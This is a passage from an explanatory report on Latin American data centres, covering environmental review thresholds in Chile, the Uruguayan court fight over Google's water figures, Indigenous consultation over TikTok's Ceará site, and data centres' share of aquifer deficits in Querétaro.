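The largest project to take this route is the 100 MW site at Lampa, on almost 22 hectares. Its developer filed a consulta in July 2026 to confirm that the project needs no review. The plans describe a buried cable of about 1.7 kilometres to the nearest substation, 300 metres short of the length that would now require review. Roa Núñez reports that developers have been choosing plots near substations to stay under that limit. A short cable disturbs less land, but its length does not show how much power the site will use. The developer says that the cooling water will circulate in a closed loop without evaporating. On 22 September the SEA asked for more information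 and suspended the procedure, and the file was still open when Montano described it at the end of that month.

The SEA's decision on Cerrillos has made mayors elsewhere uneasy. In November 2026 the municipality of Puente Alto, in the south-east of Greater Santiago, wrote to the SEA to ask whether a data centre planned for its Bajos de Mena district would be reviewed. CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* (2026) reported that the mayor, Matías Toledo, said he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos. Whether the project is reviewed will probably depend on how many tonnes of diesel it would store and the length of its power cable.

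## What can residents find out before a project is approved?

In its filing for Cerrillos, Google stated the maximum flow it wanted from its wells, and opponents could use that number to argue against the project. In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to release the equivalent figure for another Google data centre until two courts ordered it to.

The Uruguayan site is in Canelones, the department around the capital, Montevideo. Google and the government negotiated for years before the public heard of the project. MercoPress' *Google buys 30 hectare property in Uruguay's Science Park* (2021) dates the talks to the presidency of José Mujica (2010 to 2015) and reports that they continued under the next government with a strict confidentiality contract. Google submitted plans for environmental assessment in 2020. A subsidiary called Eleanor Applications bought the land in May 2021, and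 its filings used the name "Project Teros", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google breaks ground on Uruguay data center*. When the sale became public, Yamandú Orsi, then mayor of Canelones and now Uruguay's president, thanked a local team that had "worked quietly for almost 2 years".

### A request, two rulings and half a sheet of paper

In July 2022 Daniel Pena, a sociologist at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, asked the environment ministry how much water and electricity the data centre would use. The ministry extended its deadline and then refused, citing commercial secrecy and its agreements with Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Paz Peña recounts in an article for APC, an international network of digital rights groups. Uruguay's access-to-information law exempts commercial secrets, but Pena's lawyer, Carolina Neme, argued that the exemption could not apply because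 the constitution treats access to water as a fundamental right.

The first judge agreed and gave the ministry 15 days to hand over the information, according to a submission to the United Nations by APC (2023). The ministry appealed, arguing that the right to information is not absolute and that a request does not succeed merely because it concerns water. In March 2023 the appeal court found that the exception the ministry relied on could not cover the volume of water a private company intended to use. The judges wrote that, under Article 47 of the constitution, information about an essential resource comes before the economic interests the ministry was defending. They added that the refusal was "the opposite" of what the Escazú Agreement requires.

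Pena then received half a sheet of paper. It covered only the water for the cooling towers, with nothing about other uses or what would happen in a heatwave or drought.

### Where the 7.6 million litres come from

Pena's request revealed that Google's first design for Canelones, which had two data centres, would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. Context, a news site, compared this with the daily use of 55,000 people in Montevideo, a city of 1.4 million.

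The figure of 7.6 million litres a day is a maximum. Data Center Dynamics' *Google's Uruguay data center approved after reformulation* gives it as "up to" that amount, and *Espejo de agua*, a column in the magazine Sur, ties it to the period of highest demand. A rough calculation supports this. The design Google later built has a third of the original capacity and will use at most 560 million kWh a year, or about 64 MW on average, so the original would have drawn around 190 MW. Evaporating 7.6 million litres in a day, at 0.67 kWh per litre, removes about 210 MW of heat. The figure therefore fits a day on which the whole site relied on evaporation, and multiplying it by 365 would probably greatly overstate annual use.

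The Uruguayan figure works out at 88 litres a second, which would have come from the public network that supplies Montevideo, while the Chilean filing for Cerrillos gave 169 litres a second from the company's own wells. The two are easy to confuse because both come from Google projects in dry years. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) matches both figures to the right sites.

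### The drought and the second design

Pena won the appeal as Uruguay entered its worst drought in 74 years. On 4 May 2023 the state water utility, OSE, asked the health ministry to relax the limits on sodium and chloride in tap water (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2023). It had made a similar request in February. OSE mixed brackish water from the estuary into the supply, which raised sodium and chloride to double the levels the World Health Organization recommends. The government promised vulnerable people in Montevideo and Canelones enough money to buy two litres of water a day for a month. Fabiana Molina, who ran a soup kitchen outside the capital, told Context that Google's 7.6 million litres would be "squandered".

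Google replied that its water figures were preliminary and would change as the design progressed, according to BNamericas' *Google reportedly reformulating Uruguay datacenter plans*. The design did change, and in November 2023 the company confirmed a smaller project with one data centre and air-cooled chillers.

Accounts differ on whether Google was forced to change its plan. BNamericas' *Google starts construction of US$850mn Uruguay datacenter* attributes the change to the environment ministry, which would not license a water-cooled site. The industry ministry told Context that Google had withdrawn the first plan itself. The court ruling, the drought and the protests came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But without the lawsuit, the protesters would not have had an official figure to argue about.

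### What the second file left out

The second design had a fuller review, and the public could comment on Google's environmental study. The Uruguayan outlet Amenaza Roboto read the whole file for Pulitzer Center's *Google's Neighbors* (2026). Google submitted the study on 26 October 2023, the ministry's technical staff recommended approval on 30 April 2024, and the authorisation followed a month later.

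Residents could learn a great deal from the file, including that the site will have 27 diesel generators and that nitrogen dioxide nearby could reach 17 times the legal limit if all of them ran at once in a power cut. Google's study did not estimate the project's carbon emissions, but the ministry calculated them, at about 25,000 tonnes a year, because citizens asked for an estimate in public comments.

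Residents could not have obtained other information, because it did not exist when the ministry gave its approval. Google's consultants declined to model a power cut as long as the 65-hour one in 2005, even after the ministry questioned the omission. Google changed its generator supplier in 2024 without submitting the new engines' technical data sheets. The study did not assess groundwater as a separate factor. The ministry let the company finish its detailed emergency plan later, and noise measurements will begin only once the site is running. One critic of the project told La Mañana that access requests do produce documents, sometimes with limits, but that the ministry had not been asking the company for this information.

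A project file can also be too long for readers to get through. Amenaza Roboto built an AI assistant to search the hundreds of pages, checked its answers against the originals, and found that 62 of 64 statements were exact. Ana Filippini of the Movement for a Sustainable Uruguay told Global Voices that time pressure in the approval had made it hard to assess the effects of the new plan.

Google began construction in August 2024, at a cost of more than $850 million. El Observador's *Data center de Google* reported that the works were due to take 26 months. Amenaza Roboto described the building as almost finished in May 2026, and *Centros de datos y la IA darían a Uruguay "un lugar donde insertarse"* (Pintado, 2026) reported that it was still under construction in mid-October.

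### What the Escazú Agreement requires

Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the Escazú Agreement in Costa Rica in March 2018, and it came into force in April 2021. It imposes duties on governments directly, and on companies only through governments.

Under the treaty, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. The authority normally has 30 working days to answer. If it refuses, it must do so in writing, prove that a legal exception applies, and weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. A state may use the exceptions in its own law. For states that have none, the treaty lists exceptions for personal safety, national security, environmental protection and law enforcement, but not commercial secrecy. Article 6(12) also calls on governments to promote access to information that private companies hold about the environmental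 risks of their operations.

The public must be able to take part from an early stage in decisions on projects that may have a significant environmental impact, and the authority must explain how it took public comments into account. It must also publish a description of the project, its main effects and a plain-language summary. This duty depends heavily on how a state classifies its projects. If a screening rule classes a data centre as too minor for review, as Chile's now can, residents may have no procedure through which to take part.

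The treaty also lets people go to court or a similar body to challenge a refusal of information, a failure to involve the public or a decision that could harm the environment. States must keep the cost from being prohibitive and offer support, such as free legal help, to people who need it. The treaty has no court of its own, but a committee can consider complaints from the public and make recommendations, which a government may ignore.

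Uruguay's parliament approved the treaty in 2019. Chile, Mexico and Argentina are also parties, and Colombia became the seventeenth party in 2024. By the end of 2025, Brazil, the region's largest data centre market, had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Paraguay had not ratified it either, and El Salvador had not signed it. A resident of São Paulo could not then have relied on the treaty as Pena did, though Brazil has its own access-to-information law.

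The Uruguayan appeal ruling is still the clearest use of Escazú in a data centre dispute, but the judges relied mainly on the constitution's protection of water and cited the treaty in support. The Cerrillos ruling was based on the evidence about groundwater. No case has yet tested whether the treaty alone would force a government to release a company's figures.

Enforcement can be slow even where the law is clear. In October 2025 a Uruguayan asked OSE for its studies of a possible new water intake at Juan Lacaze, a project unrelated to data centres. The information watchdog, the Unidad de Acceso a la Información Pública (UAIP), ruled on the complaint nine months later. UAIP's *Resolución número 270/026* (2026) affirms that state-held information is public in principle and urges OSE to search thoroughly. UAIP cannot impose penalties, so it reminded the applicant of the right to sue.

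### Confidentiality elsewhere in the region

Beyond the Canelones lawsuit, "Big Tech's Invisible Hand", an investigation published in 2025, looked for similar secrecy across countries. Agência Pública, a Brazilian investigative outlet, and the Latin American Center for Investigative Reporting (CLIP) led 17 newsrooms in 15 countries. For nine months the reporters filed access requests, spoke to confidential sources, visited communities and tested the industry's promises in Brazil, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Paraguay.

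For *Data centers hide behind NDAs and secrets to settle in Latin America*, Agência Pública asked Brazil's energy ministry for a list of data centres seeking access to the national transmission grid, with their energy use. The ministry named 22, but 13 of them, including the one TikTok is building at Caucaia in the north-east, had asked it to keep their energy figures confidential, as Brazilian law allows. A commercial directory lists about 170 data centres in Brazil, although many of those not on the ministry's list are probably small enough to use local networks.

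A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which an official body promises not to reveal what a company tells it. Companies often sign one with a local government before they apply for any permit, so residents may learn a project's size only after officials have spent months working with the developer. The investigation's most direct testimony about NDAs comes from the United States, where Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council said that her group mostly gathers information "after the fact". The Uruguayan case is better evidence for Latin America, because the ministry cited its agreements with Alphabet as a reason for refusing to release information, and a court examined that reason. Officials cannot add an exception to the access law by promising secrecy.

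According to Global Voices, the reporters also found thousands of meetings between technology executives and government officials around the world from 2012 to 2025, on subjects that included AI, data centres, energy and taxes. In Chile, lobbyists for Amazon and its cloud business met officials at least 350 times. A meeting is not evidence of wrongdoing, and some of these may have had nothing to do with data centres. Chile's count is also high partly because the country keeps a public register of lobbying. In a country without one, just as many meetings could go unrecorded. The reporters found more unequal access in Brazil, where the finance minister took a draft data centre policy to technology companies in Silicon Valley in April 2025, but the government refused to show the text to civil society groups that asked for it.

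### Which reasons would cover a water figure?

Developers have an understandable reason to hide their identity while they look for land, because a seller who knows the buyer is Google can ask for a higher price. That reason no longer applies once they have bought the land, and Google had owned its site in Canelones for 14 months when Pena asked about the water.

Security is a sound reason to withhold floor plans, cable routes, or the position of valves and generators, but a site's daily water use seems unlikely to help an intruder. Where one document contains both, officials can black out the plans and release the water figure. Escazú requires this kind of partial disclosure.

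Competition is the most plausible reason for the secrecy, since a rival who knew a site's peak water use and cooling method could estimate its size, as the calculation above shows. But Google's later Uruguayan file contains better clues to its size, including a yearly limit on electricity use and the number of chillers, and the project went ahead. Google also reports water use at individual sites. Its campus in Chile used 397 million litres in 2023, according to BNamericas.

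A Google spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company would no longer treat water figures as trade secrets at any of its American data centres. This followed a court case in which the city of The Dalles, Oregon, tried to stop The Oregonian newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres there used. After 13 months of litigation, the city released figures for 2012 to 2021. They showed that the company was taking more than a quarter of the city's drinking water, according to the Sur column *Las guerras del agua no son virtuales*. APC pointed out in 2023 that it was unclear whether Google's new policy would apply in other countries.

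A better argument for delaying publication is that early figures are often wrong. Google's first figure for Canelones, for example, was for a site that was never built. To deal with this, an authority can publish an estimate with its date and assumptions, then replace it with measurements once the site opens, as the Mexican state of Querétaro plans to do for water.

The question will soon come up again in Uruguay, where Orsi announced a $5.7 billion data centre project of up to 500 MW by the Spanish energy company Solaria in October 2026. The industry minister said it would be five times the size of Google's, according to InfoNegocios' *Orsi, el presidente de los data centers* (2026), which covers the project's capacity, cost and jobs but not its water use. A month earlier, academics and activists at a University of the Republic event had called for more information and public participation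 in such projects, la diaria's *¿Quién paga los costos?* (2026) reports. The agreement with Solaria is preliminary, and the two sides have until some time in 2027 to confirm it. Pena waited eight months for a final ruling, so anyone who wants Solaria's water figure before the deadline would need to ask for it soon.

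## Must Indigenous peoples be consulted before a data centre is built?

TikTok's data centre at Caucaia, on the coast of the north-eastern state of Ceará, is one of the 13 Brazilian projects whose developers asked the energy ministry to keep their figures confidential. Brazil had not ratified the Escazú Agreement by the end of 2025, so residents could not rely on it. But the Anacé, an Indigenous people who live around the site, can rely on Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The convention has applied in Brazil since 2003 and requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples before taking decisions that may affect them directly.

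The Anacé say that Ceará approved the data centre without consulting them. In September 2026 federal prosecutors asked a court to keep it closed until the state consults them. By then the shell of the first building was finished.

### Who is building what at Pecém

The project began with Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian renewable energy company. In May 2024 it announced that it wanted to build a data centre in an export zone at the Pecém port and industrial complex, according to *Data Centers no Ceará* (2025), an article in a Brazilian law journal. Omnia, owned by the investment group Pátria, is now building the data centre and will run it, with Casa dos Ventos as its energy partner. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has contracted for the computing capacity. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attended the event in December 2025 where the investment was announced, according to Correio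 da Manhã's *Data Center do TikTok no Ceará será o maior do Brasil* (2025).

Reports differ on the size of the TikTok data centre in Ceará. Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026) gives an initial capacity of 200 MW, with 20 server halls across two buildings of more than 70,000 square metres each. Folha de S.Paulo's *Data center da ByteDance no Brasil enfrenta restrição dos EUA* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a 300 MW site. If the computers drew 200 MW and the whole site 300 MW, the PUE would be 1.5, which is inefficient for a new building, so the larger figure probably includes room to grow. Running at 200 MW all year would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours, a large addition to Ceará's electricity demand.

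The cost is usually given as R$200 billion (about US$36 billion) up to 2035, but Bloomberg puts the project now under construction at US$10 billion. The larger sum presumably covers later phases and new generations of servers.

ByteDance has said that the site will serve only TikTok users outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it is not designed for AI training. TikTok uses AI models to choose videos, so the site would still do a great deal of inference. Because none of those users would be in Brazil, any benefit to Ceará would have to come from jobs, taxes and investment.

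### A short study instead of a long one

Semace, Ceará's environment agency, has already allowed Omnia to build. The project still needs the last of Brazil's three environmental licences, which would let it operate.

The agency used a simplified procedure based on a short document, the simplified environmental report (RAS), instead of a full environmental impact study (EIA) and a Rima, which summarises the study in plain language for the public. Brazil's constitution requires an EIA before the authorities license any project that may cause significant environmental damage. Under federal rules from 1986, the study must compare possible sites and technologies, consider not building at all, mark out the area the project would influence, and describe how local people depend on the area's natural resources. Prosecutors, a civil society group or 50 residents can then insist on a public hearing.

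The full route takes longer. According to a Semace presentation, the agency has up to six months to review an ordinary application and up to twelve if there is an EIA/Rima or a public hearing. The review period pauses while the developer prepares any further studies.

As in Chile, officials choose early between the simplified and the full procedure, relying mostly on the developer's description. A data centre can easily look harmless at this stage because it does not process ore or have a chimney running day and night. Its largest effects come from its power line, its water supply and the noise of its machinery. The prosecutors argue that the simplified procedure was wrong for this kind of project.

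### Two figures for water

Ceará's water authorities issued permits for wells on the site that allow far more water to be drawn than the simplified report had forecast the data centre would use. After the mismatch was reported, the state and the developer responded, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brasil* collected their replies.

Casa dos Ventos replied that the permits give only the maximum flow from the wells, and that the forecast in the simplified report still stands. It had asked for two permits so that one well could back up the other. Cogerh, the state water management company, said that the site lies in a dune region with good water availability and high rainfall, and that it had classed the impact of the pumping as low. The state's water secretariat took the same position.

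The company is right that a maximum is not a forecast, as the figures for Cerrillos and Canelones also showed. But if either well could supply the site alone, having a backup explains a permitted volume of at most twice the expected use. Anything above that is spare allowance. A forecast in a study limits the operator only if the agency makes it a condition of the licence. Otherwise the legal limit on pumping is the higher permitted volume, and an assessment of the effect on neighbours should start from that.

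### What Convention 169 requires

The ILO adopted the Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention (No. 169) in 1989, and most of the countries that have ratified it are in Latin America. Under Article 6, a government must consult the peoples concerned whenever it considers a law or an administrative decision that may affect them directly. It must do so in good faith, through their own representative institutions, and "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". Under Article 7, governments should also study the social, cultural and environmental effects of planned development in cooperation with them.

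An environmental licence is an administrative decision, so the agency that issues it has the duty to consult. A company can hold meetings, hand out leaflets and hire local people, but this does not fulfil the state's obligation. "Prior" consultation means consultation before the decision, while the project can still change or move. The convention does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto, although it normally requires their consent before a government relocates them. A state that has consulted properly and failed to reach agreement may still go ahead, within the other limits of the law.

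A public hearing does not replace consultation. Anyone may attend a hearing, the agency sets the format, and nobody has to seek agreement. Brazil's federal prosecutors, the Ministério Público Federal, have also drawn this distinction outside the data centre industry. In the northern state of Pará, they investigated the licensing of a landfill over irregularities at a public hearing and the failure to consult *quilombola* communities, who descend from people who resisted slavery. Speaking in parliament does not count as consultation either. Senado Federal minutes list Roberto Anacé, a chief from Caucaia, among the participants in a hearing on a federal bill to regulate AI data centres. The senators heard his views on a general bill, but the hearing did not oblige Ceará to negotiate over Pecém.

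### Does the site affect Anacé land?

The Anacé traditionally occupy areas in Caucaia and the neighbouring municipality of São Gonçalo do Amarante, according to *Povo Anacé denuncia violações de direitos com instalação de data center* (Levi, 2026), an article from the Catholic church's Indigenous missionary council. One of their communities, Taba dos Anacé, is a reserve for families whom the authorities moved to make way for a refinery at Pecém that was never finished. Elsewhere, the Anacé claim land whose boundaries the federal government has not officially marked, a procedure called demarcation. Their complaint about the data centre, summarised from a Rest of World report in *Brazil* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025), rests partly on this wider land claim.

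Their other argument concerns water. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* reports that the site is two kilometres from the Cauípe lagoon, a protected area, and that the Cauípe river runs through the whole of Anacé territory. Groundwater often feeds lagoons in coastal dunes, so the site's wells could lower the lagoon's water level, depending on how much they pump and on the ground between them and the lagoon.

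Article 6 of the convention requires consultation when a decision may affect a people directly, and Article 13 defines territory to include the whole environment of the areas they occupy or otherwise use. A project near Indigenous land can meet that test through its water use, noise or traffic. Omnia and the state can answer that the plot lies in an established industrial zone, outside any demarcated reserve, and that the water authority found the impact of the wells to be low. This would be a strong defence if the duty to consult applied only to projects on Indigenous land, but the convention's test is wider, and a finding of low impact does not rule out some impact.

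The status of the land also determines which agency is in charge. Under a 2011 federal law, projects on Indigenous land go to Ibama, the federal environment agency, and most others go to the states. The prosecutors have sued Semace, the state agency, to make it require a better study, and their reported requests do not include moving the licensing to Ibama. Their lawsuit therefore seems to rest on the effects on the Anacé as neighbours, which are easier to prove than ownership of the plot.

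An EIA would help settle the disagreement, because it would have to examine the groundwater and the communities around the site, but it would not replace consultation. In 2023 Anacé associations and the environmental group Verdeluz Institute were already in federal court over a gas-fired power station planned for Pecém. That project had gone through a full EIA/Rima, but the Brazilian Climate Litigation Platform records their complaint that the study had made nearby Indigenous communities invisible.

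### From a complaint to a lawsuit

In late August 2025, Anacé leaders, supported by five civil society organisations, filed a formal complaint asking for the suspension of the data centre's environmental permit and for federal and state prosecutors to investigate irregularities. Federal prosecutors questioned the state's authorisation that year, and later joined the federal public defenders in recommending changes before the site opened. Such a recommendation is not binding, but it warns an authority that a lawsuit may follow.

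In July 2026 the National Human Rights Council, a federal body that includes civil society representatives, sent a mission to Ceará to investigate reports of possible rights violations connected with data centres. The mission mainly heard from Anacé communities in Pirapora, Cauípe and Taba dos Anacé, according to Brasil de Fato's *Missão do Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos investiga impactos socioambientais e territoriais* (2026). The council can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot suspend a licence.

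The prosecutors and public defenders announced their lawsuit on 10 September 2026. It is a civil public action, which Brazilian public bodies and associations can bring on behalf of a whole community. They want the court to make the opening of the data centre depend on consultation with the Anacé and on an EIA/Rima. *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok* (Monteiro, 2026) reports that they also ask for monitoring of the effects on water, the electricity system, noise and other nearby communities. They want the court to bar Semace from issuing the operating licence, or any other document that lets the site run, until these steps are complete. The prosecutors have asked for this ban as an urgent measure, to take effect before the court decides the whole case.

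The suit originally named Omnia and Semace. The state of Ceará and the municipality of Caucaia became defendants after a first court order, according to Diário do Nordeste's *MPF e DPU protocolam na Justiça ação contra data center do TikTok* (2026). Semace told the newspaper it had not received formal notice of the case and would respond once it had.

Omnia was also waiting for formal notice, but Wellyson Costa, its director for institutional affairs in Ceará, described the prosecutors' demands as additional requests that concerned only the operating phase and did not obstruct construction. The company was confident that it could supply every clarification and still open in July 2027. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling on the urgent request, and Bloomberg reported on 3 December that construction was continuing without interruption.

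The Anacé are in a stronger position than the residents of Cerrillos, whose case came to depend on a single claimant, because Brazil's constitution makes federal prosecutors responsible for defending Indigenous rights in court. The Pecém case therefore does not depend on any one resident having the money and patience to pursue it for years.

### Ceará writes a law for data centres

While the human rights mission was at work, Ceará's government was changing the rules for later projects. Governor Elmano de Freitas sent the state assembly a bill on licensing data centres and large battery installations, which was registered on 8 July 2026 (Assembleia Legislativa do Ceará, *Projeto de Lei oriundo da Mensagem N.º 9.560/2026*, 2026). The file lists four committees for the bill. The deputies passed it on 14 July by 22 votes to 6 with one abstention, and some of the governor's allies voted against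 it.

The law sorts projects into classes by size, and the class determines the procedure. Under the text approved by the Assembleia Legislativa do Ceará, the classification of battery installations also depends on their location and potential to pollute, and small ones need only one licensing stage. The official summary of the bill describes it as a licensing procedure, but Article 1 of the approved text creates a state policy to encourage data centres and battery storage. The article also recognises that only the federal government may legislate on energy, and limits the law to matters that states may regulate.

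TeleSíntese's *Ceará envia projeto para criar marco ambiental para data centers* (2026) reports that Freitas argued data centres had become strategic infrastructure for the digital economy and needed procedures suited to their technical features. The government wanted investors to know in advance what the state would require, and hoped to steer data centres towards the regions that generate renewable power. Competition was another motive. Sil, writing for the energy news site Canal Solar, noted that other Brazilian states were courting the same investors while the federal incentive scheme was still unsettled.

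Environmental activists in the public gallery shouted "shame" during the vote. They said the law could weaken environmental protection, given the impact of data centres. The government's leader in the assembly, Guilherme Sampaio, replied that the TikTok project met strict licensing criteria and that the debate should rely on science, international practice and the state's own technical staff. According to Diário do Nordeste's *Alece aprova novas regras ambientais para data centers* (2026), Sampaio attributed the dissent among allies to the technical nature of the subject and said some deputies had not had enough time or opportunity to inform themselves. That is a fair criticism, since the bill passed in six days.

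The law classes data centres by size rather than relying, as Chile does, on diesel tanks and cables. But a size class does not reflect who lives nearby or how much water they can spare. Developers may also split a large project into phases that each fall into a lower class, unless Semace adds them together. The convention may have required consultation on the law itself, since Article 6 covers legislation as well as licences, but six days in July left no time for it.

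Another bill before the Assembleia Legislativa do Ceará would require data centres to use recycled water first for cooling and other suitable purposes. New data centres would also have to submit a water management plan when they apply for a licence. The plan would give Semace a forecast of water use that it could turn into a limit.

### The new federal licensing law

Brazil's general law on environmental licensing, passed in 2025 after two decades of argument, sets the framework for state rules such as Ceará's. Lula signed it in August with 63 vetoes, and Congress overrode most of them in November. *Lei 15190* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) still requires a full impact study for projects that may cause significant environmental damage. The central question at Pecém is therefore still whether a data centre could cause such damage, which the licensing authority must judge.

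The law also offers faster routes, including a licence by "adhesion and commitment", in which a developer declares that the project meets preset conditions and receives a licence without a full individual review. Under the law as Congress left it, projects with a low or medium potential to pollute can qualify. A state that put data centres in either category could therefore license them largely on the basis of the developer's declaration.

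For the Anacé, two other provisions matter more. Congress restored a clause, vetoed by Lula, that generally gives Funai, the federal agency for Indigenous peoples, a formal part in licensing only where the government has finished demarcating the land. A people whose claim is still pending, perhaps because the state has been slow, can be left out of the process. The law also provides for a project's area of influence to be defined in the environmental study, subject to the authority's approval. The developer commissions that study and so makes the first proposal about which communities count as affected.

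These provisions cannot cancel the duty to consult. Brazil's Supreme Court has held since 2008 that human rights treaties rank above ordinary legislation, and lawyers generally place Convention 169 among them. Funai's opinion is also separate from consultation, which the state owes to the people themselves. In practice, though, a licensing officer follows the procedure in the statute. If that procedure does not prompt the agency to contact an Indigenous community, the community may have to go to court to make the agency do so, as the Anacé's allies have done.

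### Suing while the building goes up

The prosecutors asked the court to block the data centre's opening, but not its construction. This makes the request easier to grant, because a judge can forbid a licence that nobody needs yet without sending workers home or putting a loan into default. It also lets Omnia keep building, and Omnia has interpreted it that way.

Four civil society groups want the court to go further. In September, the consumer institute Idec, Instituto Terramar and two digital policy organisations, Lapin and IP.rec, called for an immediate halt to the works. *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok* (Fischer, 2026) reports their argument that continued construction could make the damage to the environment and the territory permanent before the judge rules. The groups welcomed the lawsuit, but thought that acting only at the operating stage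 could be too late.

Omnia is confident of opening in July 2027, but that date would be hard to meet if the court granted the prosecutors' request. An order for an EIA/Rima in early December 2026 would have left seven months before the planned opening. The developer would first have to write the study, Semace may then take up to twelve months to review it, and consulting several Anacé communities would also take time. The opening would therefore slip unless Semace worked unusually fast.

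Delaying consultation also limits what it can achieve. An EIA compares alternative sites, but the site at Pecém already has a finished shell on it. The Anacé could no longer persuade the state to put the building somewhere else, though they could still negotiate a lower pumping limit, independent monitoring of the lagoon, limits on noise or a say in later phases. Each month of work also increases the harm a halt would cause, which a judge must weigh against the harm of waiting.

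In 2018 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of ordinary federal law, tried to remove the advantage of building first. It adopted a rule that developers cannot defend an environmental violation by pointing out that the work is already done. But large projects have gone ahead despite court rulings against them. In August 2012 a federal appeal court halted work on the Belo Monte dam in the Amazon because Congress had authorised it without consulting Indigenous peoples. The president of the Supreme Court lifted the order about two weeks later at the government's request, and the dam began generating power in 2016.

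So far, American export policy has disrupted the project's financing more than the lawsuit has. Banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup and Bank of China had hoped to complete a US$1.2 billion loan to Omnia in November 2026. They paused when the United States announced that companies in Brazil would need a licence to buy advanced AI chips, and some will have to restart their internal approvals, according to Folha de S.Paulo. ByteDance may avoid the problem by using less advanced chips that fall under an exception, and suppliers such as Nvidia can still apply for licences.

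In early November, ByteDance was also looking for a developer for a larger second phase in Ceará, and had held early talks about another project of similar size outside the port area. Levi reports a further new project for Caucaia. For a site that has no developer yet, Ceará can consult the Anacé before it issues a licence, while the location, the wells and the size can still change.

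## Are data centres to blame for the water shortages around them?

The Anacé worry that the wells at Pecém might harm a lagoon. In the Mexican state of Querétaro and on the Indonesian island of Batam, data centres are already running and households have gone without water, and many residents blame the data centres. The New York Times (2025) concluded that data centres had contributed to or worsened disruptions in more than a dozen countries, including Mexico. Officials and companies in Querétaro and Batam reply that the shortages have other causes.

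Both sides can be partly right, because water shortages have different causes. An aquifer may lose more water each year than it gains, a waterworks may be too small to meet demand in a hot week, or a pump may fail. A data centre's water use can be tiny compared with an aquifer but large compared with the capacity of a town's waterworks.

### Sixty-eight sites on a map

Querétaro is a semi-arid state about 200 kilometres north-west of Mexico City. Mexico had 279 MW of operating data centre capacity in April 2026, 72% of it in Querétaro, according to figures from the industry association MexDC reported in Quadratin Querétaro's *Centro de datos mediano consume agua como hotel de 300 habitaciones* (2026). Another 181 MW was under construction in the state.

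On 26 November 2026 GeoComunes, a Mexican association that makes maps with local communities, published a study that mapped 68 data centres, some not yet built, against the boundaries of Mexico's aquifers. El Economista's *Querétaro concentra 17 centros de datos y proyectos sobre un acuífero* (2026) reports that 63 of them lie over aquifers in deficit, where the water that users may take each year exceeds what flows back in. Seventeen lie over one aquifer, the Valle de San Juan del Río in Querétaro, including three of the four sites larger than 100 MW. The aquifer under greater Mexico City has the second most, with 11.

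A data centre does not necessarily pump from the aquifer beneath it. As Barber (2026) points out in *The Water Squeeze Behind Mexico's Tech Boom*, it may buy water from the public network, use treated wastewater or bring water from elsewhere. Many cities and factories in central Mexico also stand over overdrawn aquifers, so a map of car plants might show much the same pattern. GeoComunes acknowledges that there is very little detailed information on the water each data centre uses.

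The San Juan del Río deficit is 56.9 million cubic metres a year. The national water commission, Conagua, calculates it by subtracting average recharge from the recorded extraction of all users, including farms, towns and factories. Barber gives deficits of 65.6 million for the neighbouring Valle de Querétaro and 22.2 million for the Valle de Amazcala. The actual deficits may differ, because some holders of water rights pump less than they are allowed to and wells without permits aren't recorded.

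The overdraft is older than the data centre boom, which began in 2020 when Microsoft announced a $1.3 billion investment. *Volúmenes de recarga y extracción de acuíferos sobreexplotados*, a table from the federal environment ministry, Semarnat, puts extraction from the San Juan del Río aquifer in 2015 at 284.1 million cubic metres a year and recharge at 191.5 million. That gap was larger than today's, but extraction may have been measured differently, so the drop is not evidence that the aquifer has recovered.

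No published breakdown shows how much of the deficit is due to data centres. An essay from Ceccam, a Mexican organisation that studies rural change, blames industry for years of overpumping in the valley. Nationally, farms used 76.3% of the groundwater allotted under concessions in 2017, public supply 14.4% and industry 9.3%, according to *Groundwaters in Mexico. Situation, Challenges and Opportunities* (Ortega-Guerrero, 2026). The shares in the valley may be quite different.

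### One well against the whole deficit

A Microsoft affiliate holds the right to draw 25,000 cubic metres of water a year from a well in Colón, a municipality in Querétaro. The title lists the San Juan del Río aquifer as the source. That volume is about 0.04% of the aquifer's deficit, so closing the well would barely slow its decline.

New data centre wells do not necessarily add to the recorded deficit either. GeoComunes found one title in the public register that it could link directly to a data centre, Ascenty 1. Conagua registered the title in October 2023 after approving the transfer of part of an older concession, so the permitted total stayed the same. But as with Google's wells in Cerrillos, actual pumping increases if the previous holder had not been pumping all of that water.

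The 0.04% also leaves out any other water source the site may have. At the median rate of evaporative cooling in the simulation by Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 25,000 cubic metres a year would cool only about 2.4 MW of computing. A large data centre would have to either release nearly all its heat without evaporation or get more water by buying from the public network, using treated water or holding another title.

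The comparison also excludes the water that evaporates at power stations. Published estimates of evaporation per unit of electricity imply that powering a 25 MW data centre could evaporate between almost no water and nearly 1.2 million cubic metres a year, mostly at plants far from Colón.

Future growth matters most. The table below estimates how much water Querétaro's data centres would use if they all ran at full power all year, evaporated water at the simulation's median rate and drew only on the San Juan del Río aquifer. These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the industry, but the last three figures would roughly double at the simulation's highest evaporation rate. The bottom row assumes that Mexico reaches the 1,500 MW MexDC expects by 2030 and that Querétaro keeps its 72% share.

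| Case | Water per year | Share of the San Juan del Río deficit |
|---|---|---|
| The Microsoft affiliate's title | 25,000 m³ | 0.04% |
| The same title at all 17 sites | 425,000 m³ | 0.7% |
| Capacity operating in April 2026 (201 MW) | 2.1 million m³ | 4% |
| With sites under construction (382 MW) | 4.0 million m³ | 7% |
| Possible capacity in 2030 (1,080 MW) | 11.4 million m³ | 20% |

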